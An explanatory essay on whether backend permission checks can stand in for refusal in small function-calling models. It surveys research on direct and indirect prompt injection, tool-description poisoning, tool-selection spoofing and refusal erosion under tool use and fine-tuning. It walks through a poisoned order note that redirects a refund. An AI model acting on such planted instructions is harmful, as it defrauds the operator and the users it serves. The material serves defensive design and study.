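# Can backend controls replace refusal when a small language model only translates requests into API calls?

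## What does a language front end do, and what would it mean to move safety behind it?

A language front end lets people operate software by typing or speaking ordinary sentences. A language model turns each sentence into a command in a fixed format, and conventional software, called the *backend*, checks the command and executes it. Phone assistants, smart-home hubs, car voice controls and customer-service tools can all work this way, and some of the models are now small enough to run on a phone. The small language model in such a system is called the *front-end model*.

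Developers train most chat models to decline requests that look harmful, and this is often a chatbot's main safeguard. Because a front-end model writes commands, developers can instead put the safeguards in the backend, where programmers have controlled access to databases and payment systems for decades. The model then only has to translate requests reasonably well.

### One request, from typed words to reply

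An online shop might run its assistant on a small local model. The model can propose calls to four functions: `list_orders`, `refund_order(order_id, amount)`, `send_message(recipient, body)` and `query_sales(query)`, which runs a database query that the model writes. Customers and staff use the same assistant, but the shop intends `query_sales` for staff only.

A customer types that the mug in order 1047 arrived broken and asks for the 18 euros back. The application puts this sentence into a prompt together with a description of each function. These descriptions are schemas, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The one for refunds might look like this:

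```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "integer"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 200}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The description helps the model pick the right function. The rest fixes the form of a valid call: two fields, both compulsory, one a whole number and the other a number between 0 and 200. The model then writes its answer:

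```json
{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_id": 1047, "amount": 18}}
```

This is a *function call* (or tool call), and it is still only text. Prakash (2025), in *Function calling using LLMs*, builds a similar shopping agent and stresses that the model only produces a data structure, which a separate program acts on. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026), in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, define the task generally. A catalogue *T* = {*T*₁, …, *T*ₖ} gives each function a name, a description and a parameter schema. The model receives a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the catalogue and a user's utterance *u*, but the definition has no term for the person who typed *u*. The model must then produce an ordered sequence of calls, each a pair ⟨name, arguments⟩ whose name comes from the catalogue.

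The backend fills that gap. It first parses the text and confirms that the call is well formed. Google, in its guide to function calling with the Gemma 4 models, tells developers to validate names and arguments before execution and warns against running whatever function the model names; a fixed dictionary of allowed tools is safer. The shop's backend then uses the login session and the order database to find facts that are not in the call: who is logged in, whether order 1047 belongs to that account, what the customer paid, and whether a refund has already gone out. If these facts permit the refund, the backend instructs the payment provider to issue it, using the shop's credentials.

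The last step is the reply. Code can fill in a template ("We have refunded €18 for order 1047"), or the application can pass the result back to the model, which writes a sentence. Google's guide treats the second method as the normal cycle. The choice affects whose words the model reads as well as the tone of the reply, because the result can contain text the user didn't write.

### FunctionGemma and newer models of its kind

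Google's FunctionGemma is a real example of a small language front end. It has 270 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was released in December 2025, according to *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026). Google's *FunctionGemma* announcement recommends it for applications with a defined set of actions whose developers are ready to fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own task. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) reports a speed of 142 tokens (word fragments) a second on a Pixel 7 Pro phone, so the model can write a short call in well under a second.

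In practice, FunctionGemma needs fine-tuning. Google reports that its accuracy on the Mobile Actions test was 58% before fine-tuning and 85% after. *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* lists the seven phone functions the test covers: turning the flashlight on, turning it off, creating a contact, sending an email, showing a place on a map, opening the Wi-Fi settings, and creating a calendar event.

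Rezagholizadeh and Samiee ran the test again in September 2026 on 961 held-out examples. The base model scored 58.8% and Google's published specialist scored 90.3%. The base model named the right function 86% of the time but got the arguments right only 59% of the time. The specialist named the right function 99.8% of the time, so nearly all its errors were in the arguments. For the shop, this means a mistaken call is more likely to refund the wrong order or the wrong amount than to send a message when the customer wanted a refund.

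Exact-match scores of this kind can overstate a model's failures. On a second set of fifteen phone functions, the two researchers' own fine-tuned version scored 76.5%, and 100% once they stopped penalizing the omission of two optional settings that the phone software fills in anyway. A high score can also hide problems, because it applies only to the catalogue tested. Google's specialist model scored 17.2% on those fifteen functions, below the untuned model's 29.3%, presumably because it kept proposing calls from the catalogue it was trained on. A shop that adds a fifth function to its assistant should therefore expect to retrain and retest it.

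Models that translate requests for a narrow catalogue have since become even smaller and cheap to build. Cactus Compute's *Needle 2* has 45 million parameters and fits in 14 megabytes, and its successor, *Needle 3*, comes in sizes from 29 to 121 million parameters. *Thimble*, a 48-million-parameter model that one person built for about $260, scores 86.3% on Mobile Actions, compared with 63.7% for Needle 2. That is within a few points of the FunctionGemma specialist, which is more than five times its size.

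### Three designs

Systems described as "function calling" differ in what the model reads and what it may write, and these differences greatly affect security.

A **pure translator** receives only the developer's function descriptions and the user's request, and it outputs only function calls. Code executes the calls and writes the reply, so the results never go back to the model. Needle 2 comes close to this by default. It has no free-text fallback and returns an empty list when no declared function can serve the request. In the shop, the customer typing the request is the only person who can give a pure translator hostile text.

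When someone asks for a refund on "my last order", the model cannot know the order number. Either the backend resolves the phrase in code, or the model calls `list_orders`, reads the result and then writes the refund call. In the second case the model is a **translator that reads results**. Needle 2 supports this design too, and its documentation describes searching for a contact and then sending a message to the contact's identifier. The same weights can therefore work in either design, and a developer can switch between them by changing a line or two of code. Once switched to the second design, the model begins to read product reviews, delivery notes and emails, any of which a stranger may have written.

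A **model that also chats** answers questions and holds a conversation as well as proposing calls. FunctionGemma is a borderline case. Google's announcement advertises "unified action and chat", by which it mostly means summarising results for the user, but the model card, reproduced on Unsloth's *functiongemma-270m-it* page, warns against using it as a direct dialogue model. General-purpose local models are a clearer case. *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) presents the Gemma 4 family as combining complex reasoning with autonomous tool-calling on Android. The Decoder reports that the family's two smallest members are the basis of Gemini Nano 4, the next version of a built-in model already on more than 140 million Android devices. Many developers will find a chatting model on the phone before they look for a translator. Such a model can do harm through what it writes to the user, even if it proposes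 no function calls.

*DRVEXO-4B-Unified* (Li, 2026) describes a conversational assistant intended for assistive exoskeletons. The assistant talks freely and proposes tool calls. Software checks each call against its schema, and the application, not the model, authorizes the device to act.

### The controls and the attacks

*Refusal* is a model's trained behaviour of declining a request it judges harmful. For example, the shop's model writes no call when asked to refund every order of the week to one card. Cactus Compute also uses the word for the empty list a translator returns when no function fits. FunctionGemma's model card lists a score of 73.7 for the irrelevance category of a standard function-calling benchmark, which tests whether a model makes no call when no function suits the request. That category doesn't cover a request to refund a stranger's order, because `refund_order` suits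 that request. The card's safety evaluations covered child safety, violent or hateful content, and stereotyping, in English only. These are the usual subjects of refusal training, but they have little to do with who is allowed to act on which order.

*Schema validation* checks that a call has the declared fields, types and allowed values. It rejects a refund with no order number, or one for 5,000 euros if that exceeds the allowed maximum. Some small models, such as Needle 2 and *Thimble*, come with constrained decoding, which blocks invalid output as the model generates it. Neither method catches a wrong order number, such as 1048 instead of 1047, because both are valid integers.

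Telling those two orders apart takes a *permission check*, in which code decides whether this caller may do this action to this object. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reduces the check to who is asking and whether that caller is allowed to do this. The backend finds order 1047 under the customer's account and order 1048 under somebody else's, so it stops the second refund. *AgentWeave* (2026) adds that the check should come after the model has selected an action, be deterministic, and fail closed, meaning that the action does not happen if the check cannot reach an answer.

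A *sandbox* limits which files, network addresses and resources a running tool can reach. In the shop, the process that executes sales queries can open a read-only copy of the sales tables and connect to nothing else. Willison (2026) endorses the same measures for coding agents: a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox; restricted outgoing network traffic; and no passwords or keys within reach.

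*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is *direct* when the user types it, as when a customer poses as the manager to get a larger refund. It is *indirect* when it is hidden in data that the model reads, as when someone writes an instruction into an order's delivery note and the model reads it weeks later because an employee asks for a list of orders. Prakash names unauthorised refunds as one possible result and suggests, among other defences, filtering out known suspicious phrases. In his December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises being wary of such filters, since an attacker can keep rephrasing the instruction. He explains that there may never be a complete fix because a language model, unlike a database engine, doesn't keep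 instructions and data apart and only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

David C prefers to see the problem as a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The shop's backend holds credentials that can refund any order. If a customer who may refund only his own orders gets the model to request a refund for a stranger's order, and nobody has written the permission check, the backend issues the refund on the shop's authority. Programmers could fix this bug in older software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model.

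### What "replace" could mean

Some researchers would rather fix the model itself. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model to write out an authorization decision before any answer or action, so that access control becomes part of its reasoning. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) take the opposite approach in *CapLite*, where code authorizes what the model proposes. Training a model to make authorization decisions might well lower the rate of bad calls, but those decisions are still model output, so David C's argument about tokens applies to them too.

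A fair test of whether the backend can replace refusal uses his worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. The test assumes that the front-end model writes whatever call the attacker wants. If a given harm still cannot happen, the backend has replaced refusal for that harm. If it can, safety still depends on the model, or on luck. A backend that denies everything would pass, so the test must also measure *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes. The result also depends on whom the refusal was supposed to protect.

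Safety could mean protecting **the backend's data** and the shop's money. A programmer can write down the rules for this, such as limiting customers to their own account and orders and capping refunds at what they paid. Refusal is poorly suited to enforcing these rules because the model has no reliable information about who is typing.

A wrong API call could harm the user. Suppose a customer has two orders and the model puts the wrong one in the refund call, or instructions planted in a delivery note prompt a call that the logged-in employee is allowed to make. The permission check passes because the caller has permission, even though the caller never asked for that call. A backend can detect the error only if it has some record of the user's intent, such as a confirmation. In other settings, the harm could be physical. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a test of language models on vehicle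 voice commands, warns that one wrongly authorized safety-critical function could cause serious harm, and concludes that the model should not be the final safety authority.

The harm could also fall on **third parties**. Suppose a customer with a valid account asks the assistant to send someone a threatening or fraudulent message. The recipient field is valid, the customer is allowed to send messages, and the sandbox permits the network connection. The harm is entirely in the message text, `body`. This is a *free-text argument*, which holds prose. A recipient, an amount or an order number is an *authority argument*, which decides whom or what a call affects. Xu and colleagues use code to check every authority argument against the user's own request, but leave the message text unconstrained. Refusal training was designed for this kind of content, and a backend that took over the job would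 have to judge prose.

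## How far can a small model's own refusal be relied on?

Suppose the shop's assistant is a phone app whose model runs on the customer's phone and sends function calls to the shop's server. The model's refusal then can't protect the shop from that customer. When a call to refund order 1048 arrives, nothing in the call proves that the model wrote it. A customer whose model refuses to propose the refund can install a model that never refuses, retrain the one he has, or send the call himself from his own login.

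Removing a downloaded model's refusals is also fairly easy. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, note that someone who has downloaded a model can study it offline, tailor attacks to it or train its safety away, while nobody monitors the model or can patch it quickly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers lastingly disabled refusal by deleting the internal signal associated with it from a model's weights. Refusal can also weaken by accident. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, note that developers compress models to fit small devices, and that compression can introduce or worsen safety faults. They conclude that responsibility for safe operation moves from the model's provider to whoever builds the system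 around the model.

This argument applies only to a user who controls the model. If the shop hosts the model on its own server, the customer can't replace it. Even on a phone, refusal may protect the owner from an instruction that a stranger hid in a delivery note, and the owner has no reason to disable refusal. In these cases, it matters how often small models refuse.

### Refusal in conversation

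Jaiswal and colleagues tested ten open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, first with 94 prompt injections collected from Reddit, GitHub, public datasets and research papers. The injections were direct, and the models had no tools. Another language model judged whether each answer complied, and people checked some of its verdicts. The researchers then tested the six models that ran stably enough with 73 *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get a model to do what it normally refuses.

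| Model | Successful injections (of 94) | Successful jailbreaks | Jailbreak runs that finished (of 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 | 49 | 53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 | 7 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32 | 1 | 55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67 | 8 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 36 | 52 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other four models, all between 3.8 and 7 billion parameters, also resisted every injection. But a good score on one set of hostile prompts is evidently a poor predictor of the score on another. Llama 3.2 3B resisted all 94 injections but failed on 36 of the 52 jailbreaks it finished, so the injection test alone could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that 3 billion parameters are enough. Qwen3 1.7B failed on 71% of the injections but only 15% of the jailbreaks it finished.

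Some of the zeros are also doubtful. Qwen3 4B did not finish any jailbreak run. Phi-3 and Mistral 7B often responded to the injections with empty answers, which the researchers counted as safe and attribute to a safety mechanism. A technical fault would have produced the same score.

Mistral 7B did much worse in a second test. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 prompts each. Mistral gave an at least partly harmful answer to 62% of the prompts, and to 46% of the plain harmful requests, which used no jailbreaking trick. The other six models ranged from 17% to 31%. Fully harmful answers were rare, between 0.4% and 8.8%, so most of the harmful answers were hedged or incomplete. Larger models tended to do better, but with only seven models the trend was not statistically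 significant (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12).

These rates depend heavily on how responses are judged. Niloy and Rahaman first used a program that searched for stock refusal phrases, and Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate was 40.8%. With a language model as judge, it was 18.4%. Much of the gap arose because the program recognized only straight apostrophes, and Llama had written 49 of its refusals with curly ones. Phi-4, the model used as judge, was also one of the seven models tested, and the researchers have not yet validated it against human ratings. I would therefore give little weight to a ten-point difference between two models in this literature.

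For indirect injection, the best figures come from Xu and colleagues' tests of undefended models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, chat, banking and travel tools and plants instructions in the data those tools return. Across 13 models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, the planted instruction succeeded in 6 to 357 of 929 attempts, or 0.6% to 38%. Within two model families, the bigger models did worse. The count rose from 63 to 115 to 181 as Qwen3 grew from 1.7 to 4 to 8 billion parameters, and from 6 to 75 to 357 across three sizes of Gemma 4. One likely reason is that a more capable model is also better at carrying out the attacker's task. Qwen3.5 was an exception, as the 9B model completed slightly more legitimate tasks than the 4B model but followed fewer planted instructions (114 against 191).

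### Why models refuse less in a function call

A refusal rate measured in chat doesn't carry over to the API calls that a front-end model writes. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched requests in plain chat and with tools available. They used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a call was unsafe, for instance because it left a required approval field empty. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when it had tools.

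The two 7-billion-parameter models in the test scored 29% (Mistral) and 10% (Command R). Command R's lower figure offers limited reassurance, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of their prompts along with the tools, so their test can't show which of the two mattered. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept each harmful request the same and changed the instructions and tools around it. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the requests in ordinary chat. It refused 96% when a system prompt described it as a tool-using agent but supplied no tools. When the researchers added the tool descriptions and still asked for an answer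 in prose, refusals fell to 55% or 40%, depending on the system prompt. When they asked for the tool call itself, refusals fell to 10%.

All eight models tested refused less often when asked for an API call than in chat, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemma 4 12B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 78%. A developer comparing it with Llama 3.1 8B in chat would see almost no difference in refusal rates.

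Rodríguez and colleagues found that the model still detects harm when a request comes with tools, since they could read from its internal activations whether a request was harmful both in chat and in tool calls. But it needed a considerably stronger harm signal to refuse a tool call, so it complied there at a signal strength that made it refuse in chat. An automated attack that adjusts the prompt's wording step by step also broke the remaining tool-call refusals more often, and in fewer steps, than refusals in chat.

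Gupta and colleagues found a weakened refusal signal in four of their five models too. Restoring the signal to its chat level eliminated only 20% of Mistral's unsafe calls and 24% of Qwen3 14B's, mostly because the model then made no call. The weakened signal therefore explains only part of the gap, and their experiments do not explain the rest.

Attackers have known about this gap for some time. *The Dark Side of Function Calling* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of over 90% in getting six leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write harmful content as a function's arguments. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between safety training for chat and for function calls, users' ability to force a call, and the lack of strict safety filters. *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that function calling can still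 get around the refusals of commercial models from five providers.

A bigger model would not remove the problem. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the tool call for 21% to 44% of harmful requests. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that also read images. Tool use increased the average share of harmful requests they failed to refuse, from 22.1% to 26.3% for proprietary models and from 40.7% to 47.7% for open ones.

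### Training for tool use weakens refusal further

A shop that adopts a small front-end model will usually fine-tune it, as Google advises for FunctionGemma. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) measured how such training affects refusal. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or writing code, then gave them both legitimate and harmful tasks.

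On the web tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on legitimate work rose from 2% to 22%. Although nobody had shown it a harmful example, its completion rate on harmful tasks also rose, from 24% to 62%, and its refusal rate fell from 32% to 8%.

The researchers trace the change to the first few words of the answer. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". The training demonstrations show tasks being completed, so they all begin with an action, and the model learns to open with an action whatever the request. Once it has started to act, it tends to carry on. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes the same decline inside the model, where fine-tuning gradually shifts and distorts the representations that refusal depends on.

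Fewer refusals don't explain all of the added harm, however. Qwen2.5 7B completed 14% of the harmful web tasks before fine-tuning and 57% afterwards, even though its refusals also rose, from 3% to 13%. Greater skill at web tasks could explain the rise in completions, but the model's success on legitimate ones rose only from 3% to 7%. On the code tasks, refusals fell after fine-tuning in all three open models and in two commercial ones.

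Hahm and colleagues confirmed that the opening words matter by forcing Llama's answers to begin with "I can't". Llama then refused every harmful web task, but its success on legitimate ones dropped from 22% to 10%. They also searched for better opening sentences, which sharply increased refusals and reduced performance on legitimate tasks by only about 1.8%. This method needs a model that can write a sentence before it acts. If a model only translates requests into API calls, its output has no place for such a sentence, and if a grammar permits only function calls, the model can't write a refusal either.

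### Training for safety can damage tool use

The shop could instead add refusals to the training data. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for this purpose, with 18,749 examples that mix harmful requests and refusals with harmless requests and correct tool use. After training on it, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters refused 80% to 89% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly malicious requests to tool-using models. One of the three had refused none before. Scores on AgentHarm's harmless tasks fell from 69% to 63% for one model and rose for the other two, so the training seemed to do little damage to performance on harmless requests.

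Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on the same dataset and got a very different result. They confirmed the safety gain, with the model's score on their own set of threats rising from 44% to 91%. But the model also largely stopped calling tools, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 17% on a standard test of multi-turn function calling and from 86% to 65% on API-Bank, which compares a model's calls with reference answers.

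Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how each team measured utility. Zhang and colleagues used AgentHarm's harmless tasks, whereas the multi-turn test requires a series of exact calls and checks the final state of a simulated system. The stricter measure is more relevant to the shop, since a refund with a wrong order number is useless. However, Sun and colleagues trained only one model, which was not among the three that Zhang and colleagues used, so their result shows that the damage can be severe, but not that it always will be.

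Their main finding is that all seven models they tested were least safe at the start of a session. They presented 400 harmful requests to the models, either at the start or after up to twenty ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely on 6% of the harmful requests when they came first and on 58% after twenty ordinary tasks. The safest model, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, went from 83% to 92%. The ordinary tasks contained nothing about safety. Replacing the model's own earlier answers with filler text preserved the safety gain, so the effect seems to come mainly from the ordinary requests. The researchers suspect that these requests put the model more firmly into the role of an agent.

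Sun and colleagues found refusal weakest at the start of a session, and they recommend letting a model complete five to ten ordinary tasks before the public uses it. This suits a long-running assistant better than a pure translator, which may receive each request in a fresh prompt and so always be at the start of a session. The application could add old requests to each prompt, but the model would have to process that extra text before every call.

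### Keeping refusal as one layer

Refusal is still worth keeping where a model already has it, because it has little downside for the shop and a sentence in the system prompt can sometimes make it much better. In Gupta and colleagues' test, a prompt with explicit safety reminders cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B. Niloy and Rahaman found that a similar reminder reduced successful jailbreaks from 50% to 10% on Mistral 7B, though they used just 20 prompts and their flawed phrase-matching judge. Refusal may also stop a threatening message to a valid recipient, which can't be caught without judging the content.

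Jaiswal and colleagues go further, concluding that external defences let more attacks through than a model's own refusal. But the external defences they tested were mostly text filters, such as lists of suspicious phrases or comparisons with known attacks, and none checked whether a caller was allowed to perform an action. Their most successful method, which they call self-defence, was also external, because a separate DeepSeek model reviewed each answer.

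Refusal is less reliable when an attacker can keep rewording a request. Gemma 4 12B refused 78% of harmful calls. If each rewording gave an attacker an independent 22% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration. A correct permission check, however, gives the same result for the tenth wording as for the first, because its result doesn't depend on the wording.

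It is unknown how these numbers apply to very small single-purpose translators. The smallest models in these tests have a billion parameters, nearly four times as many as FunctionGemma and over twenty times as many as Needle 2, and all of them are general models that can hold a conversation. A tiny translator might be harder to exploit because it can do little besides fill in calls to a few known functions. It might also translate whatever it receives, having never learned to decline anything. I guess the second is more likely, but I know of no measurement.

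The tests also focus on requests whose wording reveals the harm, such as fraud or an open demand to skip an approval. A request to refund a stranger's order looks the same as one for the user's own order.

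## How can hostile text change the function call a model writes?

Hostile text can make the model change the arguments of a call, choose a different function, or add a call that nobody requested. For example, an attacker could change someone else's legitimate refund of 18 euros on order 1047 to a refund of 200 euros on order 2210. The second refund looks as ordinary as the first, so the attacker doesn't have to get a harmful-looking request past the model.

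*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, represents everything the model receives as *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message, and *d* is a set of data segments such as tool results, retrieved documents and stored memory. The model should follow the instructions in *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as information. A direct injection places the attacker's text *x* in *u*, and an indirect one places it in *d*. The attacker looks for the *x* most likely to produce the output they want. The model doesn't keep instructions and data apart, as David C pointed out, so it may follow an instruction from any part of *C*.

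### Four routes into the prompt

| Route | Pure translator | Translator that reads results | Model that also chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Open | Open | Open |
| Results of earlier calls | Closed | Open | Open |
| Tool descriptions from third parties | Closed while the developer writes every description | Open if the application loads them | Open if the application loads them |
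| Stored memory | Closed | Open if the application adds it to the prompt | Open if the application adds it to the prompt |

**The user's message** is an input in every design. In a pure translator, the attacker is normally the person typing, who can misuse only his own login. Pasted text is an exception. If an employee copies a customer's email into the assistant and asks it to deal with the complaint, *u* contains the customer's words too. Damianakis and Psounis summarize how several AI companies rank the parts of a prompt by authority. The user's own words rank in the middle, and text quoted inside the user's message has no authority. An application can't easily use that ranking, because the pasted email and the employee's sentence arrive in the same field.

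**Results of earlier calls** never go back to a pure translator. The other two designs put them in the model's prompt, so anyone who can write to the shop's records can add text to that prompt.

**Tool descriptions** are part of the prompt in all three designs. A pure translator is safe from hostile descriptions only because, by definition, the developer writes them. If the shop adds a courier's parcel-tracking function and copies the courier's description into the prompt, the courier can influence the model's calls even if the model never reads a result.

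**Stored memory** consists of facts that an assistant keeps between sessions, such as a preferred delivery address. Once a hostile instruction gets into memory, it can affect every later session. An attacker who can forge a memory record can insert the instruction directly, without first getting the assistant to read hostile text.

### From an order note to the wrong refund

Suppose the attacker is a customer who has paid 200 euros for order 2210. At checkout, he enters a delivery note worded like a shop procedure that directs refunds on recent orders to order 2210 at its full price. The database stores the note as ordinary text.

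Weeks later, an employee asks the assistant to refund 18 euros for the broken mug in a certain customer's last order. The request doesn't include the order number, so the model calls `list_orders`, which for an employee returns the recent orders of all customers, including the notes. The application appends the result to the prompt, and the model starts writing the refund call one token at a time. When it reaches the order number, the prompt contains both 1047, in the record that matches the employee's request, and 2210, in a sentence about refunds. Nothing in the prompt reliably marks that sentence as written by a stranger. If the sentence influences the prediction enough, the model writes 2210, and then 200 as the amount.

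The call passes the backend's checks. Both values have the right type, and 200 is within the allowed maximum. The employee is allowed to refund any order, the customer paid 200 euros for this one, and it has not already been refunded. The shop pays the attacker, who also keeps his goods. If a customer had made the original request from her own account, a check that order 2210 belongs to that account would have stopped the refund.

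*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a similar attack on a support assistant, in which a customer writes a ticket that presents uploading company logs as a debugging step. Such an attack needs a source of instructions, a system that holds valuable data and a way to send data out. The shop's assistant has all three: order notes, `query_sales` and `send_message`. A note could therefore also lead the model to add calls that send sales figures to an outsider.

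Attackers used this method in early 2025, according to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). They put malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a developer's assistant read one of these files, it called a second tool and leaked data from private repositories that it could access but the attackers could not.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Third-party tool descriptions usually arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 as a standard way to connect models to tools. A program called an MCP server, often written by another company or a volunteer, sends the application a list of tools, each with a name, description and input schema. The application puts these into the model's prompt. Shen and colleagues stress that the model chooses tools based on this free text and that the protocol doesn't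 validate it. The schema can also carry hostile text, because each of its fields can have its own description.

In *tool-description poisoning*, an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's description. For example, the description of a parcel-tracking tool might include a rule about how to fill in `refund_order`. The model would read that rule with every request, even those unrelated to parcels, so the rule could affect a refund without the tracking tool ever running. An administrator who checked only which tools had run would find nothing unusual.

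In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this on tools from 45 real MCP servers. They added a poisoned tool to each server's legitimate ones, gave the model a harmless request and recorded which calls it proposed. On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded across 20 model configurations. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the attacker's call in 14.1% of cases and Qwen3 8B in 14.0%, but Qwen3's rate rose to 41.8% with its reasoning mode on, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Every model refused fewer than 3% of the attacks.

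The most successful attacks kept the same function but changed one of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.7% and 36.7% for two kinds of attack that made the model call an unrelated function. The relative gap was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, with rates of 23.0% compared with 5.3% and 2.0% in the basic version of the test. This is a problem for a front-end model because schema validation can miss a changed argument.

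The wording of an attack matters as much as the route. Wang and colleagues took hostile instructions from *InjecAgent* (2024), an early benchmark that plants instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. The moved instructions had a success rate close to zero on Qwen3 8B. According to the researchers, this is because an instruction in a tool result is the latest text in the model's context, whereas one in a description needs a condition specifying when to apply it.

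MCPTox counted proposed calls without executing them. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) also ran the tools, combining 18 models, 45 attacks and 12 frameworks, the software libraries that connect models to tools. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the scored combinations. The success rate was 0.4% against Claude Fable 5, 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro and 34.3% against Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model with a stated size. Attacks through a call's arguments again had the highest success rate, at 51.9%, while attacks through memory succeeded 11.5% of the time. Most of the successes were calls to the attacker's tool or address, and the researchers confirmed the arrival of secret data in only 12.1% of them. That figure understates the danger because many of the attacker's tools were dummies that recorded the call and sent nothing.

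None of the frameworks inspected the descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to four organizations, and all four declined responsibility for fixing it. Their simple scanner for suspicious descriptions rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. A server can also replace a description after it has been approved, so scanning it once isn't enough. The application can detect such a change by storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, when it first loads the tool.

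The application around the model can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports attack success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for the code editor Cursor. These percentages are coarse because the test covered seven applications and only four kinds of attack.

### Attacks on tool selection

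An attacker who runs an MCP server can also try to get the model to choose his tool over a legitimate one. Applications with many tools often use a search step to draw up a shortlist, from which the model picks. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) describes how to write a tool's name and description so that the tool is shortlisted and then picked, even if the attacker has little or no access to the search step or the model. *ToolTweak* (2025) notes that this is harder than a jailbreak in one way, because the description has to work repeatedly, for many differently worded requests, while a jailbreak only has to get past the model's defences once.

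Cruder attacks that imitate a legitimate tool's name also work. In *MCPSecBench* (2025), a malicious tool with nearly the same name as a legitimate one was selected in every trial. *MCPXKIT* (2025) lists a variant in which the attacker's tool has exactly the same name and a description that presents the original as outdated.

If the model in the shop's assistant chose an attacker's `send_message` over the real one, the attacker's server would receive every recipient and every message. The arguments could be exactly what the user asked for, so checking them would not reveal the attack. The backend has to check which program is behind the name. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, a framework called Pydantic AI refused to register two tools with the same name. This rule, which had nothing to do with prompt injection, blocked 14 of the 45 attacks before any text reached the model. It brought the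 framework's overall attack success rate down to 16.6%, compared with 23% to 26% for nine of the others. The shop can go further and load no third-party tools, which leaves the model only the four functions that the developer wrote.

### How often small models give in

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, some of them small, on 40 computer tasks such as fixing bugs and organizing files. They planted 56 different hostile instructions where the model would come across them while working, including in files, file names and program output. A language model judged each run, and automatic checks looked for traces such as a changed password file or a stolen document.

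| Model | Attack runs | Success according to the judge (%) | Success according to the checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,599 | 3.2 | 11.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,800 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1,599 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 814 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,599 | 12.6 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,622 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
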